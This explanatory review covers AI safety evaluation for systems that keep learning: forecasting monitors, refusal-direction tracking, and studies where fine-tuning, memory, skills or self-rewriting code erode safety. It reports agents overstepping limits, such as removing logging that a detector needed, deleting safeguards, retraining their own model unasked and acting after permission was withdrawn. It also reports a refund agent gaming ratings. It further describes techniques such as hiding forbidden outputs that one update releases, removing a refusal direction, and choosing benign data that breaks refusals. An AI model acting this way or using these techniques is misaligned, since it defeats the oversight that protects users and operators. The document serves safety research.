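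A profile leaves out stored facts, such as a password, and the system's tools and permissions, though these can matter a great deal in a particular situation. For example, giving an assistant access to a bank account makes it more dangerous even if its profile doesn't change.

Pacchiardi and colleagues set evaluators two goals. One is to map the profiles a system could reach. This includes estimating how often ordinary use leads to a harmful profile and how easily an attacker could push a safe system into one. The other is to forecast the path of a single deployed copy. If *b* is the profile, *z* the internal state and H the set of unacceptable profiles, the monitor estimates

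Pr(*b*ₙ₊ₕ ∈ H | *z*ₙ, upcoming inputs),

the probability that the copy will have an unacceptable profile *h* interactions from now.

Mapping is the main defence against accidental drift, because evaluators can simulate ordinary users in advance. Forecasting matters more against attackers, who might, for example, send a series of chemistry questions that each look like homework but together gradually weaken the assistant's refusals.

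### Sandboxes and forecasting monitors

The evidence for both goals would come from a sandbox, a controlled environment in which copies of the system go through long periods of simulated use:

1. Evaluators start many copies of the release version.
2. Each copy goes through a long series of sessions. Evaluators write some of the inputs, including attacks, and simulated users supply others in response to the system's answers. An agent that would choose its own tasks in real use can also do so here.
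3. The copies learn through every mechanism they will have after release. Feedback comes from fixed rules, simulated people or the system's own reflections.
4. At regular intervals, evaluators pause the learning, test capabilities and propensities, and then let the learning resume.
5. They train a monitor on the results. Each training example pairs a copy's state and the interactions that followed with the profile they measured later.

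Suppose evaluators run 200 copies for 50 sessions and test each one at the start and after every ten sessions. Each copy's path has six measured profiles. Pairing each profile with every later one gives 15 training examples per path, or 3,000 in all. These examples are not independent, because they come from only 200 paths.

The monitor's probabilities should be calibrated, so that about 20 per cent of the copies given a 20 per cent chance of becoming unsafe do become unsafe. The monitor should also warn operators when a copy's development becomes hard to predict. Long forecasts are especially difficult because the system's answers influence what people ask next, so the monitor has to allow for users' behaviour. A system might also detect that it is in the sandbox and act differently there.

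### The first experiments

Researchers have built narrower sandboxes for agents that learn by saving notes or skills. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduced EvoPathBench, which uses 1,800 sequences of trading tasks. The model's weights stay fixed, and an agent has five chances to update its notes or skills. Before the first update and after each one, the researchers freeze a copy of the notes or skills and test it on unseen tasks.

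Some sequences tested whether agents kept a skill while learning others. SkillBoost had the best average change, but performance fell on 21.3 per cent of paths. Another method, SkillOpt, caused losses slightly less often than saving nothing (20.8 against 23.6 per cent), but its average loss in the worst tenth of cases was larger (12.7 points against 7.5). An assessor who looked only at how often performance fell would miss these larger losses. The effect of even one update was difficult to predict, because validation checks agreed with results on unseen tasks only about 56 per cent of the time.

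EvoPathBench measures trading ability. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied safety in an environment that clears each session but keeps the agent's skill library. All 21 tested combinations of agents and learning methods saved unsafe procedures as skills, and 15 carried the harm into a new session. Checking each skill both when the agent saved it and when it retrieved it reduced harm in new sessions from 21.3 to 4.0 per cent.

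There are few tests of forecasting itself. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite one example, *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), which predicts how a language model's behaviour changes as examples build up in its context. The theory treats each example as evidence for a concept, such as a particular persona. In a simplified version, each example adds the same weight *w* to a starting value *a*, and the probability that the model adopts the persona after *k* examples is

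1 / (1 + e^−(*a* + *wk*)).

With *a* = −5 and *w* = 0.5, the probability is 8 per cent after five examples, 50 per cent after ten and 92 per cent after 15. A tester who stopped after five would see little sign of the coming change. The theory predicts such sudden shifts, but it describes learning within the context, which is lost when the session ends.

Hofmann and Mäder (2026), in *When does a network's training history predict its future learning*, tested whether a forecaster needs a network's history or only its current state. They trained small networks along 42 different histories and measured how well copies learned a new task. Adding a summary of the history made the prediction error about 21 per cent larger than using the current state alone, although with six test histories they could have detected only a large benefit. In a separate set of 1,560 training runs of up to 240 passes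 through the data, history helped early on. After 12 passes, a forecast from the history had a 30 per cent smaller error than one that simply used the network's current error, but by pass 48 there was no clear difference. If this also holds for large models, a monitor could often work from a saved checkpoint without a full record of the system's history.

*Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) describes models that predict a reasoning model's behaviour from a single example of its reasoning, including how consistent its answers would be across repeated runs. These predictors outperformed simpler methods, but the reasoning model was frozen. None of these experiments tested forecasts of how safely a general-purpose assistant will behave after months of learning.

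### Small differences that grow

Forecasting works only if systems with similar states and experiences develop similar profiles. Pacchiardi and colleagues warn that learning systems may be chaotic, in which case tiny differences would grow until prediction fails.

Suppose two copies of an assistant have almost the same conversation with an engineer, but one sentence is worded differently. As a result, the first copy saves a note that the user tests security systems, and the second does not. The first then gives fuller answers about software flaws, receives more questions about them and saves more notes on the subject. After several months, the two copies may have very different skills and habits.

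In a chaotic system, a small initial difference *d*₀ grows roughly as

*d*ₙ = *d*₀ e^(λ*n*),

where λ, the Lyapunov exponent, sets the rate. If the difference doubles every session, an error of 0.1 points in the measured profile grows to 10 points in just under seven sessions. Measuring the profile ten times more precisely would extend the forecast by only three or four sessions. Long-range weather forecasts fail for the same reason.

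Language models can be sensitive to small disturbances. *Numerical Instability and Chaos* (2026) reports that rounding errors alone can grow as they pass through a model's layers and alter its output. In *Chaos in reason* (2026), two copies wrote the same words despite a small disturbance, until a single different token made their reasoning diverge. But copies that word their answers differently may still have the same profile, for example if both refuse the same request.

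The evidence on weight updates is more encouraging. *The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş et al., 2025) found that changing a single weight at the start of training was enough to make otherwise identical networks diverge. Pre-trained networks, as any deployed assistant is, were orders of magnitude more stable, though more pre-training sometimes made language models less stable. In an image classifier tracked throughout training, the differences did not grow exponentially. The comparison with weather may therefore be too pessimistic for some kinds of learning.

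### End states that a sandbox may miss

A learning system can settle into one of several stable end states, called attractors, depending on where it starts. Testing it in a sandbox may reveal only some of them.

For example, one copy of an assistant might save an early note that its user wants to approve every command. It keeps asking and the user keeps answering, so the habit continues. Another copy might save a note that its user dislikes interruptions. It stops asking, so the user has few chances to object. If one user in 1,000 leads an assistant to form the second habit, a sandbox test with 500 paths has a 61 per cent chance of missing it. A product with a million users would have about 1,000 assistants with that habit.

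Language models already have a simple kind of attractor, the repetition loop, in which a model keeps writing the same phrase. Farid (2026) found in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* that loops in small models at first become harder to escape as they continue. Methods that made the model's word choices more random could break exact loops, but they produced no more coherent text than the best fixed setting. Farid attributes this to the repeated text that remains in the context.

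A single bad path proves that a system can become unsafe, but testing more paths can't rule this out, even if they all end well. If 3,000 random paths all end well, evaluators can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about one in 1,000 such paths end badly. This is useful evidence about how the system will develop with users who resemble the simulated ones. It is much weaker evidence about what an attacker could do, because an attacker will search for the paths that end badly and may influence the system long after the attack ends.

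### Systems that are easier to forecast

Pacchiardi and colleagues regard both obstacles as questions for experiment, and suggest four ways to design systems that avoid them.

Contractive updates make differences shrink. If two copies in states *z* and *z*′ have the same experience *e*, the update rule U must satisfy

‖U(*z*, *e*) − U(*z*′, *e*)‖ ≤ *c*‖*z* − *z*′‖, with *c* < 1.

With *c* = 0.9, 50 shared experiences reduce any difference to about 0.5 per cent of its original size. But the effects of old lessons fade at the same rate, so a strictly contractive system could not retain much for long.

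Developers can also choose the learner's intrinsic objectives, the built-in goals that guide what it explores. A curious system is more sensitive to small differences, but it reaches states that evaluators might otherwise never see. A system that tries to avoid surprise is steadier, but it may settle into a state that is hard to leave.

Gated adaptation stops a system from accumulating experience beyond the period for which forecasts are reliable. If forecasts hold for six sessions, for example, the developer could clear the assistant's memory after the sixth, though this would also erase useful lessons. Circuit-breakers pause learning or restore an earlier state when a monitor can no longer predict how the system will develop, or when the system approaches an unexplored end state. Developers would adopt all these measures voluntarily, and Pacchiardi and colleagues expect that regulation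 will probably be necessary too.

Pacchiardi and colleagues accept that it may be impossible for a general-purpose learner to avoid both obstacles, and argue that only experiments can settle the question. That is a good reason to begin the experiments, but not yet to rely on forecasts. Output filters can still block plainly harmful text, but they may miss a new ability or catch it too late. Red-teaming and trial fine-tuning already explore what a model might become, but they do not account for a deployed copy's particular experiences.

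### Tracking the mechanism behind refusals

Barez, of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, uses "differential interpretability" to mean checking whether the features behind a model's refusals have survived its latest updates. Researchers have tried a simple version that tracks the model's "refusal direction". To find this direction, they average the model's internal signals for harmful prompts and for harmless prompts, then subtract one average from the other. Removing the direction from the signals makes many models stop refusing. Researchers then calculate the cosine similarity between the directions found before and after training, where 1 means the direction is unchanged and 0 means the two are unrelated. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) reports that the refusal direction drifted steadily in three models during fine-tuning, with the largest shift in the early stages.

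Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tested whether this drift indicates a loss of safety. They repeated their three-task training with two safeguards, separately and together. One trained the model on examples of good responses, both refusals and helpful answers. The other kept its outputs close to the original model's. The results for Mistral-7B, averaged over three task orders, were:

| Training | Similarity to original refusal direction | Harmful requests answered (%) | Harmless requests refused (%) |
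|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 1.000 | 52.1 | 13.0 |
| Three tasks only | 0.737 | 69.6 | 3.9 |
| Tasks and example responses | 0.718 | 1.0 | 66.4 |
| Tasks and original outputs | 0.976 | 46.7 | 18.1 |
| Tasks and both safeguards | 0.960 | 7.1 | 60.5 |

The harmless requests were chosen to sound dangerous. Training on the tasks alone and training with example responses turned the refusal direction by almost the same amount, but had opposite effects on harmful answers. A monitor that tracked only this direction would have flagged the model that answered the fewest harmful requests and accepted one that answered nearly half of them. Part of the reason is that the original Mistral model was unsafe, so preserving its mechanism did little for safety.

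In Llama-3-8B, which was safer to begin with, removing the refusal direction eliminated 71 per cent of refusals after training with original outputs, but only 6 per cent after training with example responses. The model trained with example responses was evidently refusing by some other means, which a monitor of this direction would not have tracked.

*Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) notes that fine-tuning can also change the layer and the position in the text where researchers find the direction, so a monitor fixed on the old location may measure the wrong signals. *RefusalGuard* (2026) compares a group of directions before and after training, which could reveal changes that a single direction misses. Barez imagined checking about 50 features, so these results do not refute the proposal, but they mean that operators cannot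 yet replace behavioural tests with such checks.

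## Do tests on one version tell us about the next?

The results of a behavioural test describe the version tested. Developers who release updates often assume the results are also some evidence about the next version, at least when the update is small and the new data are harmless. People who want limits or guarantees on updates are more doubtful. A theorem from 2026 supports their doubts, and experiments show that earlier results can be badly misleading after an ordinary update, though they aren't always.

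### Same answers, different updates

Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, define alignment before and after an update. Let O be a set of forbidden pairs, each made up of an input and an output that the model must not give, such as a request for help with a bomb and a set of working instructions. A model *f* is aligned before the update if

*f*(*x*) ≠ *y* for every pair (*x*, *y*) in O.

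Let V be the data for the update. One step of gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network, changes the weights θ in the direction that reduces the error L on those data fastest:

θ⁺ = θ − α∇L(θ; V),

where α is the step size. The model is robustly aligned for V if it still avoids every forbidden output after one such step of any size. This is a minimal requirement, since real updates usually take many steps.

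Testers who see only inputs and outputs can in principle check the first property, but Bakman and colleagues prove that such testers cannot certify the second, even with unlimited questions. The proof covers any forbidden pairs and any update data, harmless or not, under a few technical conditions. One is that the model makes some error on the update data, because otherwise the update would change nothing.

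A model with two weights shows why. Suppose

*f*(*x*) = *w*₁*w*₂*x*.

The weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both multiply to 1, so the two versions give the same answer to every question. Now train each for one step of size 0.1 on a single example, *x* = 1 with the correct answer *y* = 1.1, using the squared-error loss ½(*f* − *y*)². Both versions start with the answer 1, but each weight moves in proportion to the *other* weight:

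| | Weights (1, 1) | Weights (10, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer before the update | 1 | 1 |
| Change in *w*₁ | +0.01 | +0.001 |
| Change in *w*₂ | +0.01 | +0.1 |
| New weights | (1.01, 1.01) | (10.001, 0.2) |
| Answer after the update | 1.02 | 2.00 |

One version moves slightly towards the correct answer and the other overshoots it by 0.9. The answers depend only on the product *w*₁*w*₂, but the effect of the update depends mainly on *w*₁² + *w*₂², which is 2 in one version and about 100 in the other. Questioning the model cannot reveal that sum. A designer could also choose weights that produce a particular answer after the update. Weights of 20 and 0.05, for example, would give an answer of about 5.

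The proof applies the same idea to a large network. It writes the last layer as a product of two matrices and inserts an invertible matrix A together with its inverse:

W₂W₁ = (W₂A)(A⁻¹W₁).

A cancels out of every answer but still affects the gradient, so a designer can choose it to make one training step produce a particular forbidden output. In a short summary of the work, Bakman and colleagues add that a layer with hidden width *h* can conceal up to *h* − 1 forbidden outputs (4,095 for a width of 4,096), and that a single update brings them all out.

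The theorem shows that a robust model and a fragile one can give identical answers, so we cannot certify a model's future behaviour from its present answers alone. It does not show that any model in use is fragile.

### Language models built to fail

Bakman and colleagues also built fragile versions of two small language models, Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B. They tested each one before and after a single training step on 32 harmless instruction-following examples. The tests covered harmful requests, honesty on trivia questions, and privacy, which meant not revealing facts the model was supposed to have forgotten.

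| Test | Original Llama, before → after | Fragile Llama, before → after | Fragile Mistral, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe responses to harmful requests | 97.5% → 97.3% | 95.4% → 8.5% | 94.8% → 4.4% |
| Correct trivia answers | 58.8% → 58.2% | 54.9% → 6.2% | 61.4% → 12.6% |
| Score on "forgotten" facts (lower is better) | 0 → 0 | 0 → 1 | 0 → 1 |

The failure depended on the update. When the step used a different set of general instructions, the fragile Llama's share of safe responses fell to 22.3 per cent, but its trivia score hardly changed. A step on school mathematics problems did little damage in any of the three areas. However, another fragile Llama, built for steps ten times as large, failed after one step on mathematics. Its average harmfulness rose from 1.03 to 4.85 on a scale from 1 to 5.

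Bakman and colleagues used random sequences of tokens, instead of harmful text, to measure how much a model could hide. They counted a sequence as hidden if the model gave it a probability of at most 10 per cent before the update and at least 90 per cent afterwards. They attached LoRA adapters of rank 2, 4, 8 and 16 to the Llama model, and the largest number of sequences it could hide grew roughly in line with the rank. This matches the theory, but they varied the number of trainable weights in one model and did not compare models of different sizes.

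They acknowledge that they made these models fragile on purpose and that nobody knows how often such fragility arises in normal training, though they suspect that milder forms do occur. The language models also did not match the originals exactly, so a thorough enough test might have told them apart. However, a developer could train a fragile model to pass any known benchmark. The clearest risk is therefore to a company that downloads a model from a supplier it has no reason to trust, tests it, and then trains it on its own data.

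### Harmless data can weaken refusals

Ordinary models can also lose safe behaviour when they are fine-tuned. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tested Llama-2-7b-Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo on 330 harmful requests in 11 categories, before and after fine-tuning. Training on ten deliberately harmful examples was enough to remove GPT-3.5 Turbo's guardrails. Fine-tuning on popular harmless data sets also made both models less safe, though less so. Qi and colleagues suggested that the models might be forgetting their safety training, or that learning to be more helpful might conflict with refusing harmful requests.

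The choice of harmless examples matters a great deal. Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*, scored the answers of Llama-2-7B-Chat from 1 (safe) to 5 (most harmful), using two harmless data sets:

| Training data | Harmfulness, first data set | Harmfulness, second data set |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.18 | 1.18 |
| 100 random examples | 1.13 | 1.21 |
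| The full data set | 1.38 | 1.61 |
| 100 examples selected for their effect on safety | 3.47 | 3.71 |

The selected examples did about as much damage as openly harmful ones, which gave a score of 3.55. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) notes that such harmless examples can pass content filters, so a developer who screens the data still has to test the updated model.

An experiment by Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, bears most directly on whether one version's results carry over to the next. They made two extra versions of Llama-3.1-8B by training it on 256 or about 10,000 examples of refusals. Then they fine-tuned all three versions on ordinary instructions and measured the share of harmful requests that received unsafe answers:

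| Version | Before | 100 examples, all weights trained | 100 examples, LoRA | 5,000 examples, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6.2% | 75.4% | 2.4% | 44.8% |
| With 256 refusals | 0% | 85.7% | 24.5% | 58.8% |
| With about 10,000 refusals | 0% | 59.6% | 11.0% | 31.2% |

On this benchmark, a tester would have rated the two extra versions equal and the original worst, but after each of the three updates, the version with 256 refusals was the worst. A perfect score on this benchmark did not predict how 100 ordinary examples would change a version, though a wider set of tests might have shown a difference between the versions earlier.

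Training all the weights also lowered the original model's score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, from 68.6 to 55.0 per cent, and a developer would probably have rejected the update for that reason alone. The LoRA update with 5,000 examples would have been easier to approve, because the MMLU score fell only to 65.3 per cent and the score on a reading test improved. Yet unsafe answers became seven times as common after that update.

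The amount of damage varied widely between these studies. Training on one hundred random examples had almost no effect on the model that Guan and colleagues used, but it severely damaged the fully trained models in the later study. The models and training settings differed, so a developer cannot assume that a published figure applies to another system. The damage may also be sudden. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) describes models that stayed stable for several training steps and then failed quickly, so a series of good results does not show that the next result will be good.

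### One update after another

A system that keeps learning goes through many updates. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado trained three models on a series of tasks in different orders, and all three became less safe whatever the order. The share of harmful requests answered rose by an average of 16.6 percentage points for Mistral-7B, 27.7 for Llama-3-8B and 6.4 for Gemma-2-9B.

Further training sometimes lowered the rate. In one order of tasks, Mistral's rate reached 72.9 per cent after the second task and fell to 57.9 per cent after the third. Three rounds of training on code alone raised the rate by 17.5 percentage points for Mistral and 22.9 for Llama, so the damage did not depend on training on different tasks. Training also removed some unwanted caution. The original Llama refused 72.4 per cent of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, and after the three tasks it refused 12.3 per cent.

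Training on new preferences can also displace old ones. In the *LifeAlign* experiments by Li and colleagues, scores on earlier sets of preferences were 13.4 points lower after ordinary training than they had been just after the model learned those preferences. With the *LifeAlign* method, they were 0.9 points higher. These scores combine a judge's ratings with measures of how closely the wording matches a reference answer, so they are only a rough guide to safety.

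### Narrow training with broad effects

In the experiments above, models mostly became more willing to comply with harmful requests. Emergent misalignment is a wider change, in which training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when they trained GPT-4o to write insecure code. The model then sometimes answered questions unrelated to programming by expressing a wish to harm people or take over the world.

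*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the best-known figure from that work, about 20 per cent misaligned answers, came from eight questions chosen afterwards because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6 per cent. Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with 240 prompts, comparing models trained on insecure code with the same models trained on secure code. The effect appeared again in GPT-4o, but only two of 12 open models, each with more than 200 billion weights, showed it in both training runs. Three others showed it in one of two runs.

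Schreiber and Goldstein also found that models with better alignment scores at the start tended to lose more during the training on insecure code (a correlation of −0.60). This may be partly because high scores have further to fall, and they caution that the correlation may reflect a general sensitivity to fine-tuning. Even so, it is another reason not to treat a good result before an update as a sign of resilience.

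Other experiments have produced both higher and lower rates. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports misaligned answers in 26.8 per cent of cases after narrow training on medicine, 34.5 per cent after finance and 27.3 per cent after sport. *Position* (2026), which calls for stronger evidence in this field, reports 5.88 and 4.52 per cent after training on unusual but non-malicious preferences, including aesthetic ones. These rates are close to the 4.01 per cent that another group found after training on deliberately bad code.

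A single rate can also hide what has changed. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) trained eight open models on each of 13 narrow data sets and used 3,202 test items to compare each trained model with its earlier version on eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and flattery. Models with nearly the same overall rate could have very different profiles across these behaviours. For 12 of the data sets, they also trained control models on the same prompts with good answers. These showed almost no misalignment, so the problem came from the content of the answers rather than from fine-tuning itself. They trained each model only once on each data set, so the individual profiles may vary between runs.

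### Updates that left safe behaviour intact

Safe behaviour often survives further training. In the fragility experiments, a single training step barely changed the original Llama, and several models kept most of their refusals after small LoRA updates. When Ruellan and Benavides-Prado combined their two safeguards (example responses and closeness to the original outputs), all three models answered harmful requests no more often, on average, than before the training. Llama answered 1.1 per cent of them, averaged over six training orders. One drawback was that needless refusals on an easier set of harmless requests rose from 4.8 to 10.4 per cent.

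The training signal may matter as much as any safeguard. In *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) studied reinforcement learning that rewards a model only for answers a program can check, such as the solution to a mathematics problem. They found that this training maintained or improved safety in models with 7 and 32 billion weights, tested on 1,418 harmful prompts from five collections.

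Their explanation treats an answer as the result of one of many possible reasoning paths. Let *s* be the probability that a path leads to a safe answer and *g* the probability that it leads to a correct one. Training multiplies the chance of choosing each path by *w* = e^(*g*/β), then rescales the chances to add up to 1. A larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point. The change in safety is then at most

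|Cov(*s*, *w*)| / E[*w*],

where Cov is the covariance and E the average, both taken over the original model's paths. If safety and success are unrelated, the covariance is zero and safety stays the same.

Suppose half of a model's paths succeed, half fail, and β is 1. If 90 per cent of each kind are safe, training doesn't change overall safety. If 80 per cent of the successful paths and all of the failed ones are safe, training lowers overall safety from 90 to about 85 per cent.

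Solving equations plausibly has little to do with refusing to help a criminal. A reward based on user satisfaction is different, because some users are more satisfied when the model complies, as in the CodeBot example. Checkable rewards also have to be hard to cheat. Schreiber and Goldstein cite work in which training a model to exploit its rewards caused emergent misalignment, even though the training data contained nothing harmful.

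### Trial updates, access to weights and repeated tests

In a trial update, testers copy the model before release, train the copy with the learning rule the model will use in service, and repeat the safety tests. A trial with 100 ordinary examples would have shown a difference between the two versions of Llama that both scored 0 per cent. Trials could help a developer choose between candidate models, or check whether measures such as protecting safety-relevant weights work.

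Passing a trial is weaker evidence than failing one. If testers had tried the fragile models only with small steps on mathematics problems, they would have found little wrong. A useful set of trials would vary the data, the order of tasks and the step size, including steps larger than the developer plans to use. It could not cover every case, since even ten tasks can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways. A malicious builder who knew the trial data could presumably also design a model to pass.

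Outsiders can run some trials without seeing the weights. Qi and colleagues did this through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, but the only training setting they could control was the number of passes through the data. Testers who have the weights can vary the step size, examine intermediate checkpoints and measure gradients directly. In the two-weight model, anyone who saw the numbers 10 and 0.1 could calculate the jump to 2.00 in advance.

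For a language model with billions of weights, nobody yet knows which patterns signal fragility, but researchers have some leads. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal signals before narrow training could predict how well aligned its answers to particular prompts would be afterwards. Guo and colleagues traced lost refusals to the end of the network. Copying the final layer's signals from the original model into the fine-tuned one restored 96.9 per cent of the original preference for refusing. The fine-tuned model apparently still recognised harmful requests but no longer acted on that recognition. However, they diagnosed this failure after it happened, and their method cannot yet predict one.

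Testing after each update avoids the problem that the theorem identifies, because the tests support a claim only about the version tested. The work on emergent misalignment suggests that these tests should cover subjects unrelated to the update and compare several separate behaviours with those of the previous version. Testing checkpoints during training also helps. Schreiber and Goldstein found that misalignment usually appeared after a model had learned most of its task. In five of the seven runs that showed the effect, stopping earlier avoided it and kept at least 90 per cent of what the model had learned.

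If a test finds that refusals have weakened, a small number of safety examples can restore them. Guo and colleagues brought unsafe answers back to 0 per cent with ten safety examples after a 100-example update, and with 50 after a 5,000-example one. But both extra versions of Llama had also scored 0 per cent just before 100 ordinary examples undid their safety training. A developer who relies on this repair therefore has to test again after the next update, and may have to repeat the repair.

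## Do memory and self-modification count as changes to the assessed system?

The fine-tuning experiments all changed a model's weights. Most agents in use today keep their weights fixed and change their notes, skills, tools or instructions instead. Researchers disagree about whether these changes make earlier test results outdated.

### Where to draw the line

Barez, of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, counts only weight changes as continual learning. ChatGPT recalls a user's name by looking it up, which leaves the model unchanged. The main argument is that weight changes are harder to repair, since an operator can delete a harmful document but cannot yet reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights.

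Pacchiardi and colleagues count persistent memory as learning because it changes how a system behaves in later sessions. Barez co-wrote their paper, so the two positions probably address different questions, namely whether an operator can undo a change and whether the old test results still hold after it.

Other safety researchers count every lasting update as continual learning, but judge its risk by whether it is bounded and whether people can read it. On this view, a short text file is fairly safe, but a memory made of stored neural activations may be almost as worrying as new weights, especially if many copies of the system share it.

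Experiments suggest that changes outside the weights can greatly affect how safely a system behaves, so an assessment that leaves them out could miss important effects.

### Four routes to unsafe behaviour

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested agents that improve themselves through experience. It examined changes that such agents can make to their model, memory, tools and workflow (the sequence of steps in which an agent calls its model).

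The tests of the model route covered systems that train on tasks they generate themselves, such as Absolute Zero, which invents coding problems and then solves them. All these systems became less safe, and the decline was gradual in runs of 200 training steps. SEAgent, which operates a computer, lost its ability to refuse harmful instructions and no longer avoided phishing websites.

SE-Agent is a coding agent that stores strategies from past work in memory. After three rounds of ordinary software repairs, its refusal rate for malicious code requests fell from 99.4 to 54.4 per cent, and the rate of successful attacks rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent, even though its model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, did not change.

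In another memory test, seven models received records of past cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. The models often repeated whatever had earned good feedback, even when it was wrong for the new case. One medical assistant reassured a user who had been shot and suggested deep breathing. On average, 71.8 per cent of responses were unsafe when the models had the records, compared with none when they did not. The researchers wrote the records themselves, so this figure is a poor guide to how often the problem would occur in use.

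They also ran a customer-service agent for 100 simulated rounds and tested it every ten. The agent showed no sign of a problem at round 50, but at round 60 it suddenly became much less safe. According to the logs, it had recently granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and begun to associate refunds with good ratings.

In the tests of tools, eight models each handled 25 pairs of tasks. The agent could write a tool, such as one that unpacks archive files, during the first task and reuse it in the second, where careless use was dangerous. On average, 65.5 per cent of the second tasks ended unsafely. In about half of these, the tool itself was vulnerable, and in the rest the agent used a sound tool carelessly. Agents also had trouble spotting malicious code hidden in public software projects. The best model refused to turn such a project into a tool only 7.28 per cent of the time.

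A program called AFlow searched for the best workflow for coding tasks. The workflow it selected produced three answers and combined them in a final step. The refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 36.3 to 5.6 per cent, because the final step could favour a more detailed answer even when it was more harmful.

Simple fixes only partly restored refusals. Telling SE-Agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules raised refusals to 66.9 per cent, still far below the original level. A safety reminder in the workflow raised refusals to 13.1 per cent. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) also found that such reminders gave only superficial protection.

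The memory and workflow results are strong evidence against assessing the weights alone, since the weights were identical before and after. Relying on readable changes also has limits, because the workflow was short and looked innocuous, and a reviewer could easily have approved it.

### Skills that preserve a mistake

Agents can also save a successful procedure as a skill, including any unsafe steps. In an example from Mao and colleagues, a user asks Claude Code to write a script that sends local settings files to a team server, and to save the script as the standard setup. Later, someone asks for the standard setup on a fresh copy of the project. The agent follows the saved skill and sends that person's settings to the outside server, though the same request would have been safe without the skill.

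For an unsafe step to carry over to a later task, the agent has to write it into a skill, retrieve that skill and follow it. All 21 combinations of agent and learning method saved unsafe skills, but two never retrieved one in a new session. A behavioural test can therefore miss an unsafe skill if none of the test questions lead the agent to retrieve it.

In two combinations that Mao and colleagues studied more closely, harm in new sessions rose from 16.0 to 35.3 per cent after only three malicious tasks, and to 41.3 per cent after nine. SafeEvolve, their method for checking skills, greatly reduced the harm, but the share of harmless tasks the agent completed in new sessions fell from 53.3 to 40.7 per cent. A version that tries to preserve useful steps kept completion at 52.0 per cent, with slightly more harm.

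### Agents that rewrite their own code

Some agents edit the software around the model, and an assessor who tracked only the weights would not record these changes. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) describes a coding agent that rewrites its own code while the underlying models stay frozen. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the agent's score on a set of programming tasks rose from 20 to 50 per cent, according to *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026).

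*Masked Erosion* (Liu and Long, 2026) points out that this agent also removed logging that its own hallucination detector needed. The paper's experiments concern overlapping safeguards. In one, an agent's notes held login details for several apps, some belonging to other people, and the agent had four written rules on how to avoid misusing them. As long as one rule was enough to prevent misuse, deleting another made almost no difference that a test could detect.

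In one run, the agent's acceptance check approved three safeguard deletions in a row, although it looked for harm in every relevant task in its test batch. The final version misused login details in 2.5 per cent of runs with the original model and in 57.5 per cent with a weaker model given the same instructions. Because So and colleagues planned most of the deletions in their study, the results do not show how often agents would remove safeguards on their own. But they show that safety evidence applies to a particular combination of model and instructions. An assessor can look for hidden losses of protection by removing each safeguard in turn and repeating the tests.

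Old test scores can also keep an unsafe program in use. In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models rewrite agents' code to make it cheaper to run. One rewrite saved the result of a permission check and reused it until the user's access token changed. The rewritten agent passed every test until the researchers introduced a way to withdraw permission without changing the token. It then kept acting after permission had been withdrawn.

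In 22 of 48 histories, the system kept choosing an unsafe program because of its old scores, even though its archive contained a correct one. Updating the scores removed all the failures on the original tests. But on independent tests, only 43 of the 48 final programs were fully correct, and three were unsafe.

*Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) describes a similar agent that rewrites itself. Its developers ran it in isolated containers and did no dedicated safety audit of the evolved versions. They warn that outside such containers, unintended changes could spread in ways that are hard to audit or reverse.

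An agent may change weights that an assessor assumed were fixed. In *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, a September 2026 report by the AI security company Irregular, agents doing routine maintenance retrained and replaced their own underlying model without being told to, and such retraining could remove learned refusals.

### Why months of memory are hard to simulate

Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* argues that if testers filled an agent's memory with invented notes before release, the memory would lack a realistic history even if its size were realistic. In real use, a note affects what the agent does, which affects what happens to the agent and what it writes next. Invented notes have not been through this process, in which some notes survive and others disappear.

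Reproducing the history could take months. If an agent handles 100 tasks a day, one after another, for 180 days, repeating them at ten minutes per task would take 3,000 hours, or 125 days without a break. Testers can run many copies at once, but they cannot split one copy's history between machines, because each task may depend on notes from earlier ones. They would also need simulated customers and colleagues who react as real people would.

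Redwood Research is mainly concerned that one copy of an AI could write a harmful aim into a shared memory and pass it on to others, a risk it describes as speculative. The refund agent shows a simpler problem, in which one rating changed later behaviour. Testers can avoid simulating the agent's history by waiting until after release and testing a copy with its real memory, but by then users may have encountered the problem.

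### What is easier with memory than with weights

Readable notes can help an operator trace a failure, as the refund agent's logs did, but an unsafe note may look reasonable. Mao and colleagues had a language model rate how legitimate the unsafe steps in saved skills would look to a reviewer, and the average ratings ranged from 3.0 to 4.2 out of 5. If the memory consists of neural activations, people cannot read it directly.

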